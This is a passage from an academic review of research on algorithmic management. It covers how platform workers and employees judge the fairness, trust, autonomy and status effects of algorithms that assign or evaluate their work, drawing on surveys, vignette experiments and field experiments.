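The most direct comparison of the two uses among platform workers is a survey of 435 Uber drivers. Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues first reported it at a conference in *Fair Dealings with Algorithms* (2024), then more fully in *Do algorithms play fair* (2025). They asked drivers about algorithmic decisions that match them with passengers and those that evaluate their performance. Like Lee, they treated matching as a mechanical task and evaluation as a human one.

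Université Laval's *Les algorithmes gestionnaires d'Uber sont-ils perçus comme équitables* (2025) summarises research that measured fairness with concepts from organisational justice and examined which features of a procedure affected drivers' judgments. Judgments of evaluation depended mainly on consistency, a lack of bias and respect for moral and ethical standards. The chance to express a view and to contest unfair treatment mattered only for matching.

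The result may seem surprising, since a call-centre agent's bad score stays on file while a picker soon finishes a bad list. Jabagi attributes it to transparency. Drivers know roughly how Uber evaluates them but not how it matches them with passengers, and they often make up their own stories about how the algorithm works. The stakes may also matter, since a driver whose income depends on the next trip has more reason to appeal than a picker does.

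But the result doesn't necessarily mean that drivers are content to have no say in their evaluations. A survey can link a feature to fairness only if drivers disagree about it. If nearly all of them thought contesting a rating was hopeless, that belief would explain none of the differences in perceived fairness, even if every driver resented being unable to contest ratings successfully.

Drivers who considered matching or evaluation decisions fairer were also more satisfied with their jobs. They also believed more strongly that Uber valued their work and cared about their wellbeing, which researchers call perceived organisational support. *Fairness in Algorithmic Management* (2024), a companion paper also based on 435 Uber drivers, found that the fairness of outcomes mattered especially for this belief. Drivers evidently judged the company partly by how it matched them. These are correlations,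 though, and a driver who likes the job may rate everything about it more favourably.

Jabagi and colleagues report that perceptions of fairness differ between the two uses. Their survey can't be used to estimate a task difference, $D$, because it had no comparison group of drivers with a human dispatcher or evaluator. It does show that matching can raise questions of voice and appeal that people usually associate with evaluation.

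### What workers suspect and what they can know

Many platforms pay a bonus to workers who reach a target. Executives and advocates told Kumar and Narayanan in interviews that orders slow down just as a worker nears the target, and that workers think the platform does this on purpose. Kumar and Narayanan call this "algorithmic cruelty" and treat it as an actual practice, but they offer no dispatch data to confirm it.

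The slowdown could be real without being deliberate. Suppose riders get a bonus for 20 deliveries in a day. Many will reach 18 or 19 late in the evening, after the dinner rush, when there are fewer orders for everybody. Riders close to the bonus also have a reason to stay online, so more of them compete for those orders. And a rider will probably remember a slow half hour before the twentieth delivery better than one before the seventh. A fair test would compare riders one delivery short of the target with riders who have just passed it, in the same area at the same time. Platforms have the data to do this, but workers don't.

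Platforms deny some accusations of this kind. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, Uber disputes that its app slows offers to drivers who decline low fares. In Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, a driver named Dreni says he gets less work whenever he challenges Uber over a passenger's complaint. If enough drivers believe this, they will stop challenging complaints, whether or not it is true.

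| What workers suspect | Who reports it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders slow down just before a bonus | Interviewees in India, describing workers' views | Demand falls late in the day |
| New workers get more orders than experienced ones | An interviewee in India, passing on workers' complaints | New workers may accept more orders or work in busier areas |
| A lower score led to longer waits | A Didi driver, from experience | Fewer passengers or more drivers at the time |
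| Disputing a complaint leads to less work | An Uber driver, from experience | The complaint itself may lower the driver's priority |

The third suspicion is the most plausible, because there is separate evidence that scores can affect assignment. Even so, the Didi driver couldn't know how long he would have waited with his old score.

Workers in India also disagreed with the researchers about who was managing them. When asked who decides on orders, pay and bonuses, they mentioned a supervisor, a team leader, a store manager and "a team in Bangalore". Many thought that the app only carries out people's decisions. People do write a platform's rules, but this belief lets workers suspect favouritism even when software assigns every order. The bar code at Alibaba may have seemed fair partly because pickers didn't imagine a person behind it.

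Most of the workers were unfamiliar with AI. One who had heard of it complained that he often got orders in the opposite direction from where he was going, and suggested that the company should use AI to assign orders along his route. His complaint would be a poor example of algorithm aversion, because he objected to his assignments but apparently not to a machine making them.

Many of the Chinese complaints are also about the rules or the quality of the assignments. One rider said the system sometimes sent him in the wrong direction, and another said recent orders had been few and far away. A Didi driver said drivers with both relevant certificates get more orders. Liang and colleagues see this as unfair to drivers without them, though another driver with both certificates agreed with requiring them.

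A survey in the same study found much more favorable views. Among 260 riders and drivers, those who felt more strongly that algorithms controlled their work also considered the algorithms fairer. The correlation was 0.71, very high for two attitudes. The survey's wording may have contributed to this correlation. One item in the control scale is that algorithms "intelligently" assign the worker's workload, and workers who think the assignments are bad are unlikely to agree with it. The scale also combines assignment, tracking and ranking, so the result can't show which of the three seemed fair to workers.

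The researchers also recruited survey respondents and interviewees differently. Most of the questionnaires came through an online survey site, while all the interviewees were found at rest and charging stations. Semujanga and Parent-Rocheleau's survey of gig workers had a similarly favourable result. It seems workers can think a system is fair overall and still have many complaints about it. One of Liang's interviewees complained about the order with two minutes left but also said the system generally assigned orders by proximity, without problems.

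### Riders with and without a human manager

*How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2024) includes a comparison group that most platform studies lack. Li and Bitterly surveyed 400 food delivery riders in the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Linyi. For half the riders, an algorithm assigned orders, punished delays with fines or suspensions, and decided on dismissals without human involvement. The other half used the same kind of app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, changed unfair assignments and helped riders challenge automatic penalties.

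Li and Bitterly measured trust with questions such as whether riders were willing to let management influence matters important to them. They also asked about three qualities that usually lead people to trust a manager: ability, integrity and benevolence. Riders rated integrity by how fair, consistent and principled management was, and benevolence by how kind, warm and caring it was.

| Average rating (1–7) | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and human manager | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
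|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.62 | 4.33 | −0.71 | −0.49 |
| Benevolence | 3.44 | 4.90 | −1.46 | −1.09 |
| Ability | 4.79 | 5.21 | −0.42 | −0.09 |
| Integrity | 4.35 | 4.77 | −0.42 | +0.23 |

The last column adjusts for 19 other factors, including experience, income, the number of orders, training, city and freedom to choose orders and hours. The differences in ability and integrity are then no longer significant. Riders managed by an algorithm alone still trusted management less, but there is no clear sign that they considered it less fair.

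Benevolence accounts for most of the remaining gap in trust. In the adjusted analysis, each extra point of benevolence went with 0.36 more points of trust, so the part of the gap that runs through benevolence is

$$-1.09 \times 0.36 \approx -0.39,$$

or about four-fifths of the total of −0.49. This calculation assumes that seeing management as kind makes riders trust it. Riders gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, and a rider who already trusts management may be readier to call it kind.

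The adjusted trust gap is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost one point to almost zero (p = .046). Riders were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and their jobs differ in more than the type of manager. Riders with human managers are attached to a delivery station and mostly work regular full-time hours, which probably suits people who mind supervision less. Adjusting for 19 factors helps with this but creates another problem, because one is how meaningful riders find their work. If a good manager makes the job feel more meaningful, the adjustment removes part of the manager's real effect.

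A more basic difficulty is that these human managers did useful things. A rider whose station manager replaces an impossible order has good reason to call management caring, whatever the rider believes about machines' emotions. Li and Bitterly also ran three experiments to separate the effect of a manager's actions from the effect of the manager being a human or an algorithm.

In the first study, 400 employees in the United States imagined delivering food under a manager called Ari, who was either a regional manager or an AI system. Both versions of Ari assigned orders, tracked whether they arrived on time, paid for deliveries and deducted money after a customer complaint. HKUST (2025), the Hong Kong university where Li and Bitterly work, reports that perceived benevolence again explained why the type of manager affected trust. Since both versions of Ari did the same things, the extra help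 that riders got from real managers can't fully explain the difference in trust.

Ari both assigns and evaluates work, however. Comparing the two tasks would require four conditions, but the experiment has only two, and both combine assignment with evaluation. People might trust the AI less because it assigns orders, because it deducts money, or because it does both. The combination is realistic for a platform, but a low rating for an AI that does both can't show that people reject algorithmic assignment itself.

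### When workers want a manager who cares

The other two experiments varied how much a worker would want sympathy. In one, a driver on the last delivery of the day either had no problems or was hit by someone who ran a red light. Participants were more inclined to switch away from the AI manager when there was an accident. In the other, an employee asked for a week off, either for a holiday or because their mother had died. The request was always granted, and in each situation the human manager and the AI sent the same email. Participants minded the AI more when it sent condolences than when it approved a holiday.

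Li and Bitterly (2025), in *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them*, conclude that AI managers can earn about as much trust as human managers in routine work, such as coordinating delivery orders. This conclusion fits the common answer's view of assignment, but it fits less well with the first experiment, in which Ari's deliveries were routine and people still trusted the AI less. The threat of deductions may have made the job seem less routine, or people may want some benevolence from anyone who controls their pay.

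Human managers aren't always benevolent either. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management*, a poster by Li and Bitterly on the same research, reports an experiment with supportive and abusive workplaces. In the supportive workplace, people rated their trust in a human manager at 4.50 out of 7 and in an AI manager at 3.34. In the abusive one, they rated the human at 1.85 and the AI at 1.89. These nearly equal ratings resemble the reactions to bad results in Bankins and colleagues' vignettes.

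One of Liang's interviewees had an unhelpful station manager, who transferred an order to him that was about to be late and told him to mark it as delivered, although the customer hadn't received it. The customer complained, and the platform fined the rider 400 yuan. The station manager promised to sort it out by the end of the month but still hadn't when the rider left the job.

Platform work therefore contradicts the idea that assignment is naturally the acceptable use of algorithms, although it doesn't show that people prefer to have a person assign their work. Sending the nearest rider to a restaurant doesn't require sympathy, so software can do it well, and at least one Indian worker wanted more of this kind of assignment. But a rider who has just had an accident needs somebody to reassign the order, which is assignment, and to make sure it doesn't count as late, which is evaluation.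 He would probably want the same person to do both.

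## Experiments on why people resent being judged by a machine

When Lee asked people to explain their low ratings for an algorithm that evaluated a call-centre worker, some doubted that it could judge a tone of voice, and others called the idea demeaning. Their comments couldn't show how much each reason mattered, but psychologists have since run experiments to test such reasons. None of these experiments has all four cells, so they can't estimate the task difference, $D$. They are still relevant to $D$, because a reason for disliking algorithmic evaluation supports the common answer only if it applies less strongly to algorithmic assignment.

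### Qualities that are hard to count

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that people see algorithms as reductionist. On their account, people assume that an algorithm works only with numbers and therefore misses qualities such as leadership (quantification). They then conclude that it can't make sense of the numbers it does have (decontextualisation). Suppose a call-centre agent's average call gets longer one month because she has been taking the angriest customers from her colleagues. A supervisor might know this, but software that records only call length would count the longer calls against her.

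If people think this way, that would help explain why most of Lee's participants gave the algorithm little credit for being consistent and unbiased.

In the first of five experiments, 199 Mechanical Turk workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either managers or an algorithm chose the employees based on "a variety of factors."

| Average rating | Managers | Algorithm |
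|---|---|---|
| Fairness (1–7) | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| Attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.53 |
| Attention to figures such as hours and client billing (1–7) | 5.00 | 5.07 |
| Number of factors considered | 5.98 | 7.46 |

Participants found the algorithm unfair because they thought it neglected the factors that mattered, even though they thought it considered more factors than the managers did. Perceived attention to personal qualities correlated with fairness at 0.51, compared with 0.19 for attention to figures.

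These participants had to guess what information the algorithm used, but in the second experiment Newman and colleagues told people. They emailed a survey to more than 13,000 employees of a large private university, and 1,654 completed it. The employees knew that personnel policy was going to change, but not how. Each participant read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, run by either a human resources team or an algorithm. Decisions were based on either figures, such as hours worked and project completion rate, or qualities, such as leadership skills and potential for growth. Newman and colleagues call this a field experiment, but the university never introduced any of the processes, so it is really a vignette experiment with unusually well-chosen participants.

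Using an algorithm lowered the fairness rating by 0.17 points, from 3.52 to 3.35, and using figures lowered it by 0.28, from 3.58 to 3.30. Employees also felt less committed to the university when they imagined either change. They therefore objected to a human team that counted hours much as they objected to an algorithm, which is consistent with people disliking reductionism and not just machines.

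The algorithm's disadvantage was about half a standard deviation in the first experiment and only a tenth in the second. The samples were very different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the objection came from assumptions about what the algorithm would leave out. Newman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to decontextualisation, meaning that even an algorithm with the right information may seem unable to put it together, but plain dislike of being judged by software would also explain it.

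### Does more information help?

The last two of the five experiments, both with students, gave the algorithm plenty of context. In one, 197 students read about performance reviews for sales staff, based on sales figures, customer surveys and a video in which each employee explained the year's difficulties and achievements. Students rated the review's fairness at 4.35 when a manager did it and 3.87 when an algorithm did. They also agreed more strongly that the algorithm would "just reduce me to a number" (4.80, against 4.03 for the manager) and take their performance out of context (3.85 against 3.30).

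In the statistical analysis, these two beliefs accounted for much of the difference in fairness, in the order the theory predicts. This result may show less than it seems to, because "reduce me to a number" is already a complaint about unfair treatment. A student who disliked the idea would probably agree with every critical statement about it.

In the other, higher-stakes experiment, 213 students prepared for a five-minute video interview, believing that the best performers would be shortlisted for job opportunities. The researchers sent them home before recording anything. Some students expected a human evaluator and some an algorithm, and half of each group learned the criteria, such as the quality of past accomplishments, facial expressions and tone of voice. The human evaluator with known criteria seemed fairer than the other three combinations. Knowing the criteria did not make the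 algorithm seem fairer, presumably because students doubted that it could use them well. A human evaluator with undisclosed criteria did not seem clearly fairer than the algorithm.

In Pomrehn and Wehner's experiment, by contrast, disclosing details about the data lowered participants' ratings of the manager. Employers can't assume that explaining the criteria will make an algorithm or a manager popular.

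Despite the title of their paper, Newman and colleagues didn't vary how biased the human decision-maker was, and no participant read about a manager who had a favourite. Their experiments can't establish that people would choose a biased manager over a reductionist algorithm, and some people apparently wouldn't. Sugitani, Togawa and Motoki (2025) report an exception in *Socially excluded employees prefer algorithmic evaluation to human assessment*. Someone whose colleagues ignore them has little reason to expect a human evaluator to notice their hidden qualities.

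*Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* reports that university students rated AI a fairer evaluator than teachers, and attributes this to the students' belief that AI is more transparent. A teacher's mark also reduces an essay to a number, so people may object less to an algorithm in grading than in a performance review.

Reductionism predicts a positive $D$ in many workplaces, because judging a worker well nearly always requires knowing things about them that are hard to count, while choosing the next pick list mostly requires knowing where the goods are. Newman and colleagues suggest that people might accept algorithmic decisions about plant and equipment. *Perceived fairness of algorithmic decision-making and university teachers' job burnout* similarly distinguishes evaluating teaching, which depends on context, from more objective tasks such as allocation.

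But some assignments need context too. The nurse with a family funeral on Saturday and the Peruvian analyst who works well under pressure could both lose out if software uses only what is in its records. The theory predicts resistance wherever a decision depends on knowing the person, which includes quite a lot of scheduling.

### Objecting to the algorithm or to the surveillance

Software can't evaluate calls without recordings, so a call-center agent who objects to algorithmic evaluation may object to being watched rather than to being judged by software. Pomrehn and Wehner's participants found evaluation creepy even when a manager did it. To separate the two objections, an experiment has to keep the amount of surveillance the same and change only whether a person or software does the watching.

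In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran an experiment with students on Zoom. Small groups thought up themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly monitored them. The AI was actually just a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to think up attractions alone.

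In the first version, with 157 students, the assistant came and went and gave the criticism aloud, while the AI feed stayed in the room and sent it in writing. In the second version, with 117 students, both monitors stayed throughout, with no video, and sent the same written message.

| Outcome | First version, person | First version, AI | Second version, person | Second version, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
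| Students who criticised the monitoring | 6.6% | 30.9% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Average number of ideas | 8.37 | 6.07 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Felt autonomy (1–7) | not measured | not measured | 4.61 | 3.91 |

The second version is the better test, and it showed a smaller effect on criticism. Seven of the 60 students with the AI monitor complained, compared with none of the 57 with the human monitor. Students monitored by the AI also had fewer ideas and felt less free.

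Schlund and Zitek propose that people expect a human to understand what they are doing and an algorithm to misread it. They therefore feel they must behave in ways the algorithm will recognise, and resist because they have lost control. A student thinking hard while staring out of the window, for example, may doubt that software can detect this. The data support this explanation for the complaints but not for the number of ideas, because students who felt less autonomous didn't produce noticeably fewer. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may have made students uneasy or distracted. Students may also have worked harder for a research assistant because they wanted to help a person.

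Schlund and Zitek asked 107 Americans to recall one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. Participants rated their autonomy lower with AI (2.81) than with a person (3.32), and reported more desire to avoid, criticise or trick the AI. The events were real but not comparable, since someone might remember exam software that tracked their eyes and a boss who looked in once a week.

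In an earlier conference abstract, *I'll Be Watching You* (2021), Schlund and Zitek also reported that people felt that monitoring by AI invaded their privacy more than monitoring by human managers did.

The surveillance was the same in the Zoom experiments, so the difference in reactions must come from who seemed to be doing it. In real workplaces, introducing an algorithm usually increases the surveillance as well, since a supervisor may listen to three calls a month and software can process all of them. A call-centre agent would then object both to being monitored by software and to being monitored more, and these experiments measure only the first objection. The employer could remove much of the second by having the software score only three calls a month.

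### Monitoring to judge and monitoring to help

Schlund and Zitek's largest experiment varied the purpose of the monitoring. In November 2022, they asked 814 Americans to imagine selling products by telephone. A person or an algorithm would analyse a sample of their recorded calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback to help them develop.

| Purpose | Autonomy, person | Autonomy, algorithm | Intention to quit, person | Intention to quit, algorithm |
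|---|---|---|---|---|
| To judge | 2.85 | 2.49 | 4.92 | 5.20 |
| To help | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.55 | 4.34 |

The design has the same structure as the four-cell test for $D$, with two purposes in place of two tasks. For autonomy, the difference between the human–algorithm gaps is

$$(2.85 - 2.49) - (3.03 - 3.18) = 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51,$$

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. People felt less free under the algorithm when it judged them, but not when it helped them. The small advantage for the algorithm in the second row isn't significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer software as a coach.

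The intention to quit followed the same pattern, but less clearly. Among people being evaluated, replacing the algorithm with a person lowered it by 0.28 points, which could be chance (p = .072). Keeping the algorithm but changing its purpose from judging to helping lowered it by 0.86. Based on these numbers, an employer worried about resignations would do better to use the scores to help workers than to have a person produce them.

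Even when a human monitored the imaginary salespeople's calls to help them, their autonomy was rated only 3.03, well below the middle of the scale. The low rating may reflect an objection to surveillance itself, but the experiment had no unmonitored group to compare it with.

The purpose of the tracking may explain why two studies seem to contradict each other. In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*) found that people accepted tracking of their behaviour more readily when only technology did it than when humans were involved. They expected less negative judgment from the technology and therefore felt more autonomous. Schlund and Zitek found that people felt less autonomous under an algorithm, but point out that Raveendhran and Fast studied settings closer to feedback than to evaluation. If nothing depends on the result, people mainly fear that somebody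 will think badly of them, which they avoid when only software tracks them. A misunderstanding does more harm when pay or promotion depends on the result, so people then want a judge who might understand.

Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if employers promise that a system is for developmental feedback and then use the results to judge people. That promise would be hard to keep on gig platforms. *Developmental or evaluative?* describes how evaluations there can reduce a worker's eligibility for tasks.

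Lost context may also affect how workers respond to monitoring. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that decontextualisation is an overlooked influence on whether workers comply with surveillance or resist it, since most research concentrates on control. They use three waves of survey data from 435 European crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

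Autonomy doesn't clearly predict a positive $D$. Fear of being misread applies mainly to evaluation, because a picker's scanner gives instructions without judging the picker. But assignment can restrict people more directly, by dictating where they go next and how fast. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, practices of this kind had the strongest links with reduced discretion. It is an open question whether workers feel less free when an algorithm scores them or when it directs them, and Schlund and Zitek's experiments include only scoring.

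### The status of a job that software can manage

Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, attribute the resentment to a loss of status, meaning the respect and admiration of other people. People believe that algorithms can handle only simple matters, so they infer that if an algorithm manages your job, the job must be simple and you must be easy to replace. This explanation doesn't depend on how well the algorithm manages people.

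Jago and colleagues published their plans for all five of their studies before collecting data. In the first, 229 full-time American workers rated the status of their current job at 5.14 out of 7, and at 4.67 if an AI replaced their boss. In the second, 203 people without full-time jobs expected less status from remote data work under an algorithm (4.21) than under a person (4.69). Yet when they could choose which real job advertisements to look at, 51% picked jobs with an algorithm as manager. Jago and colleagues think that curiosity and the pandemic, which had made work scarce, may account for this. Still, the result suggests that people may not avoid something they expect to dislike.

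The third and fourth studies tested whether having an algorithm as a boss makes work seem simpler. In the third, 203 people imagined analysing social media posts under a new boss. They expected others to see the work as less complex if the boss was an algorithm (3.84 against 4.37), though the effect on status was only marginally significant. In the fourth, 802 participants considered either their own new job or a colleague's.

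| Average rating (1–7) | Human manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of own job | 4.78 | 4.46 |
| Complexity of colleague's job | 5.01 | 4.42 |
| Own status | 3.81 | 3.57 |
| Colleague's status | 4.32 | 3.84 |

The loss of complexity was nearly twice as large for a colleague's job as for one's own, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. If the difference is real, workers may underestimate how much having an algorithmic boss lowers other people's opinion of them.

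Jago and colleagues measured complexity instead of varying it, so their results could also mean that low status makes a job seem simple. A direct test would describe the same job as demanding to some people and routine to others. If the explanation is right, people told that the work is demanding should have less reason to infer anything from its manager.

For the fifth study, Jago and colleagues built an automated manager with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It assigned 202 people to name a coffee shop, commented on their first suggestion, then scored their second from 0 to 50, with a dollar bonus for the best. Everyone had the same software manager, but half believed it was a person. To maintain this belief, the researchers delayed the feedback by 20 seconds, about the time an attentive manager would need to type it.

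Participants who believed that their manager was an algorithm expected the company to see them as having less status, and they still felt this way after the task, though the task was only one short exchange about a coffee shop. The same program wrote all the feedback, so its quality can't explain the difference. The study took place before ChatGPT came out, and an expectation based on the belief that software can manage only simple work could weaken as people see software do harder work.

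This explanation gives no reason to expect a positive $D$. Tasks may look interchangeable if software can choose your next one, and the result may look easy to check if software can grade it. Both imply a simple job. The managers in these studies assessed the work and also assigned tasks or gave instructions, so we can't tell from the results which role did more damage.

Status could even make algorithmic assignment worse than algorithmic evaluation for skilled workers. A technician may be proud that a manager chose them for a difficult repair. This would fit Pomrehn and Wehner's finding that using an algorithm reduced people's chance to show their abilities more in assignment than in evaluation. The pickers at Alibaba had less of this status to lose, which may be part of why they didn't mind the algorithm.

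### Respect and individual consideration

The coffee-shop study also measured interactional justice by asking whether the company treated participants politely and with dignity and respect. Participants who believed an algorithm was evaluating them expected less of this treatment beforehand and felt they had received less afterwards, although their manager had been exactly as polite as everyone else's. People evidently feel respected in an evaluation partly because a person has spent time on them, even if only 20 seconds, and the same time from a computer counts for less.

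Disrespect is hard to separate from reductionism. Newman and colleagues note that refusing someone a promotion without looking at all the facts would itself feel disrespectful. They think doubts about accuracy mattered more than disrespect in most of their experiments, because participants had no strong attachment to the companies they read about and so had less reason to care whether those companies respected them. But they didn't measure respect. An experiment could separate the two by giving people an algorithm they knew to be more accurate than their manager and seeing whether they still felt insulted.

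Surveys of employees point to the same conclusion but don't settle it. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* found a correlation between such evaluation and satisfaction that ran mainly through a feeling that the organisation dehumanised people, not through workload. *Relative devaluation in AI transitions* cites evidence that algorithmic evaluation can feel disrespectful when it ignores what an individual contributes. The paper itself hypothesises that visible scores make professionals feel that less visible work, such as mentoring, counts for less. A teacher who spends an hour helping a new colleague might reasonably resent a dashboard that makes that hour look idle.

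Disrespect should produce more resistance to evaluation than to assignment, because only evaluation judges the person. There is little direct evidence for this, since Bankins and colleagues asked about dignity and respect but didn't compare the gaps for the two tasks. Workers can also find it insulting to take orders from a machine all day.

### What might ease the resistance

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 workers for *Human-AI Interaction in Human Resource Management* and identified six kinds of burden that people associated with AI evaluation: emotional, mental and social burdens, and concerns about bias, manipulation and privacy. The list is a useful corrective to experiments that each test a single explanation, because the same worker can fear a biased score and resent the recording that produced it. They concluded that transparency, understandable decisions and human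 intervention could reduce these burdens.

Getting what they asked for in an interview may not change how people feel. In Newman and colleagues' interview experiment, telling students the criteria did not improve their opinion of the algorithm. Human intervention has worked better, but its effect depends on the kind of intervention. In the third of their five experiments, Newman and colleagues asked 189 people to rate a company's process for setting annual bonuses. In one version, an algorithm decided alone. In another, a human resources team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. In a third, the team made the decision and could consult the algorithm, and in the last, the team decided without an algorithm.

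Participants found the two processes led by humans fairer than the two led by the algorithm, by about half a standard deviation. Newman and colleagues conclude that letting a human make small adjustments did little to make the algorithm-led process seem fairer, and that the option of consulting an algorithm did little to reduce the perceived fairness of the human-led one. With fewer than 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the adjustments. But a call centre that wants to keep its scoring software could fairly easily try having the supervisor listen to the calls and form a view before looking at the score.

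## A field experiment in which AI graded employees

In *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence in Employee Performance Evaluation*, Qin, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe a field experiment in which either AI or human managers evaluated employees' performance, using a structured procedure and a lot of data. The employees considered the AI both fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. In most experiments on the subject, by contrast, people find an AI evaluator less fair than a manager.

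The human–algorithm gap for evaluation, $G_{\text{eval}}$, was therefore negative, meaning it favoured the algorithm, whereas in Lee's call-centre story it was 2.72 points in the manager's favour. The experiment didn't include task assignment, so we can't use it to compare the gap for evaluation with the gap for assignment. We also can't use the assignment gap from the Alibaba pickers, because they were different workers in a different job. But the negative gap is a serious problem for the claim that workers naturally resist evaluation by software.

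### Managers who caught up

Employees also performed better when AI evaluated them than when a manager did. Some managers narrowed this gap, and seeming fair helped them more than evaluating accurately. A reputation for accuracy helped less when employees thought the manager was unfair. This makes sense because an agent may believe her supervisor's scores are correct and still not try harder if she expects the supervisor's friends to get the promotions.

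Qin and colleagues conclude that competition from AI makes it more important for managers to treat people fairly and build good relationships with them. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because an experimenter can randomly give employees an AI or a human evaluator but can't randomly decide which managers seem fair. Employees may call their manager fair because they are doing well.

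Academe Blog's *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a review of nine studies published between 2019 and 2025. The review found that AI made evaluations more consistent and reliable, but employees did not automatically trust them more or consider them fairer.

### Why real employees might disagree with vignette readers

The kind of work is one likely reason. People expect software to be better at structured evaluation based on data than at judging a tone of voice. But the fact that the work can be counted can't be the whole explanation, because the university employees in Newman and colleagues' second experiment objected to decisions based on figures even when a human team made them.

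Another reason is that employees know their managers. Vignettes usually refer only to "a manager", and readers seem to imagine a competent one, since nobody who read about Chris's manager in Lee's experiment mentioned that managers make mistakes. An employee who has worked under several managers has probably seen one make mistakes.

An experiment by Yunshil Cha, summarised by the University of New Hampshire (2025), shows that the kind of manager people imagine matters. The 120 participants imagined a supervisor who was biased either against them or in their favour, and rated their trust in an evaluation by the supervisor or by AI.

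| Supervisor's bias | Trust in the supervisor | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Against the employee | 2.71 | 4.66 |
| In the employee's favour | 5.08 | 4.43 |

The human–algorithm gap for trust is −1.95 in the first row and 0.65 in the second. Trust in the AI hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference comes from trust in the supervisor. Participants trusted a supervisor biased in their favour more than they trusted the AI, which suggests that people don't object to bias as such. Sugitani and colleagues' finding that socially excluded employees prefer algorithmic evaluation fits this pattern.

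The result of the evaluation may matter too. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people rated AI as 0.53 points fairer than a human resources manager after an unfavourable decision, but found no significant difference after a favourable one. Bankins and colleagues had found only that a bad result removed most of the manager's advantage. If many real employees get worse grades than they hoped for, AI could look better in a workplace than in a vignette that doesn't mention a grade.

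Qin and colleagues' experiment can separate these reasons only in part. Employees whose managers seemed fairer came closer to the performance of employees under AI. This suggests that the choice of manager matters and that an AI that beats the average manager may not beat a good one. But every evaluation was structured and used plenty of data, so the experiment can't compare this work with work that can't be counted. It also didn't ask anyone to rate an imagined manager, so it can't show how much real experience contributed. A vignette about the same job and data would help. If outsiders rated the imagined manager much higher than employees rated their real ones, the difference would probably come from experience.

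### When employees learn that feedback comes from AI

*Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports less encouraging results from an earlier field experiment, in which AI gave employees feedback on their performance. The feedback improved productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI offset the benefit.

This finding is hard to reconcile with Schlund and Zitek's vignette about telephone sales, in which people felt no less free under an algorithm than under a person if the purpose was to help them. It doesn't directly contradict Qin and colleagues, because productivity isn't a measure of fairness. An employee might think an AI's comments are fair but still take them less seriously than a manager's.

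Disclosure did less harm among employees who had been with the company longer. They may have seen enough human feedback to be less impressed by it, or they may feel more secure in their jobs. Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to experienced staff and having managers give feedback to new staff.

### Which employees prefer AI

In the working paper *Employee Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-driven Performance Evaluation Systems*, Bol, Brown and LaViers (2023) argue that employees differ too much for a general preference to mean much. In two vignette experiments, American Mechanical Turk workers imagined working for a robotics company, where they spent half their time selling robots and half training customers. Their monthly bonus depended on their evaluation.

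Participants voted on whether a human manager or an AI should evaluate them, using a scale from 1 (strong preference for the human) to 5 (strong preference for the AI). Both evaluators would use the same records, including sales, customer surveys, local unemployment and extreme weather. Participants also learned that other departments already used the two systems with equal success.

The first experiment varied whether the business environment was stable, with little changed from earlier years, or unstable, with the business disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic and a financial crisis. The second varied whether people worked from home or in a shared office when they weren't with customers. Participants also said how far they agreed that they had faced discrimination at work, and answered 21 questions that measure social intelligence, the skill of understanding people and handling social situations.

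| Group | Average vote (3 = no preference) |
|---|---|
| Stable environment | 2.96 |
| Unstable environment | 2.43 |
| More past discrimination, working from home | 3.59 |
| More past discrimination, shared office | 3.11 |
| Less past discrimination, working from home | 2.47 |
| Less past discrimination, shared office | 2.71 |
| Lower social intelligence | 3.38 |
| Higher social intelligence | 2.46 |

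People in the stable environment had almost no preference between AI and a manager, while those in the unstable one preferred a manager. Bol and colleagues attribute this to doubts about whether AI would allow for unusual circumstances, the same complaint about lost context. For example, a salesperson who sells half as many robots during a lockdown wants an evaluator who won't judge that month's sales against the previous year's.

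The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. In the unstable version, the AI and the manager also had no experience evaluating anyone under such conditions, whereas in the stable version both did. People may trust an inexperienced manager more than an inexperienced AI, even when conditions are stable. Bol and colleagues found a significant effect only through doubts about the AI (0.21 points), but the estimated effect through confidence in the manager was nearly as large (0.17).

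They also dropped 26 of the 150 participants for misremembering the environment, which left 71 people in the stable version and 53 in the unstable one. If the groups started out the same size, 22 of those 26 came from the unstable version, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

Past discrimination had a clearer effect. People who reported more of it were more favourable to AI in both experiments. In the second, the link was strongest among those working from home. Bol and colleagues suggest that a manager who never chats with an employee relies more on stereotypes. But in the second experiment, people who reported more discrimination weren't significantly more likely to say AI would be fairer, so it isn't clear that fairness explains their votes.

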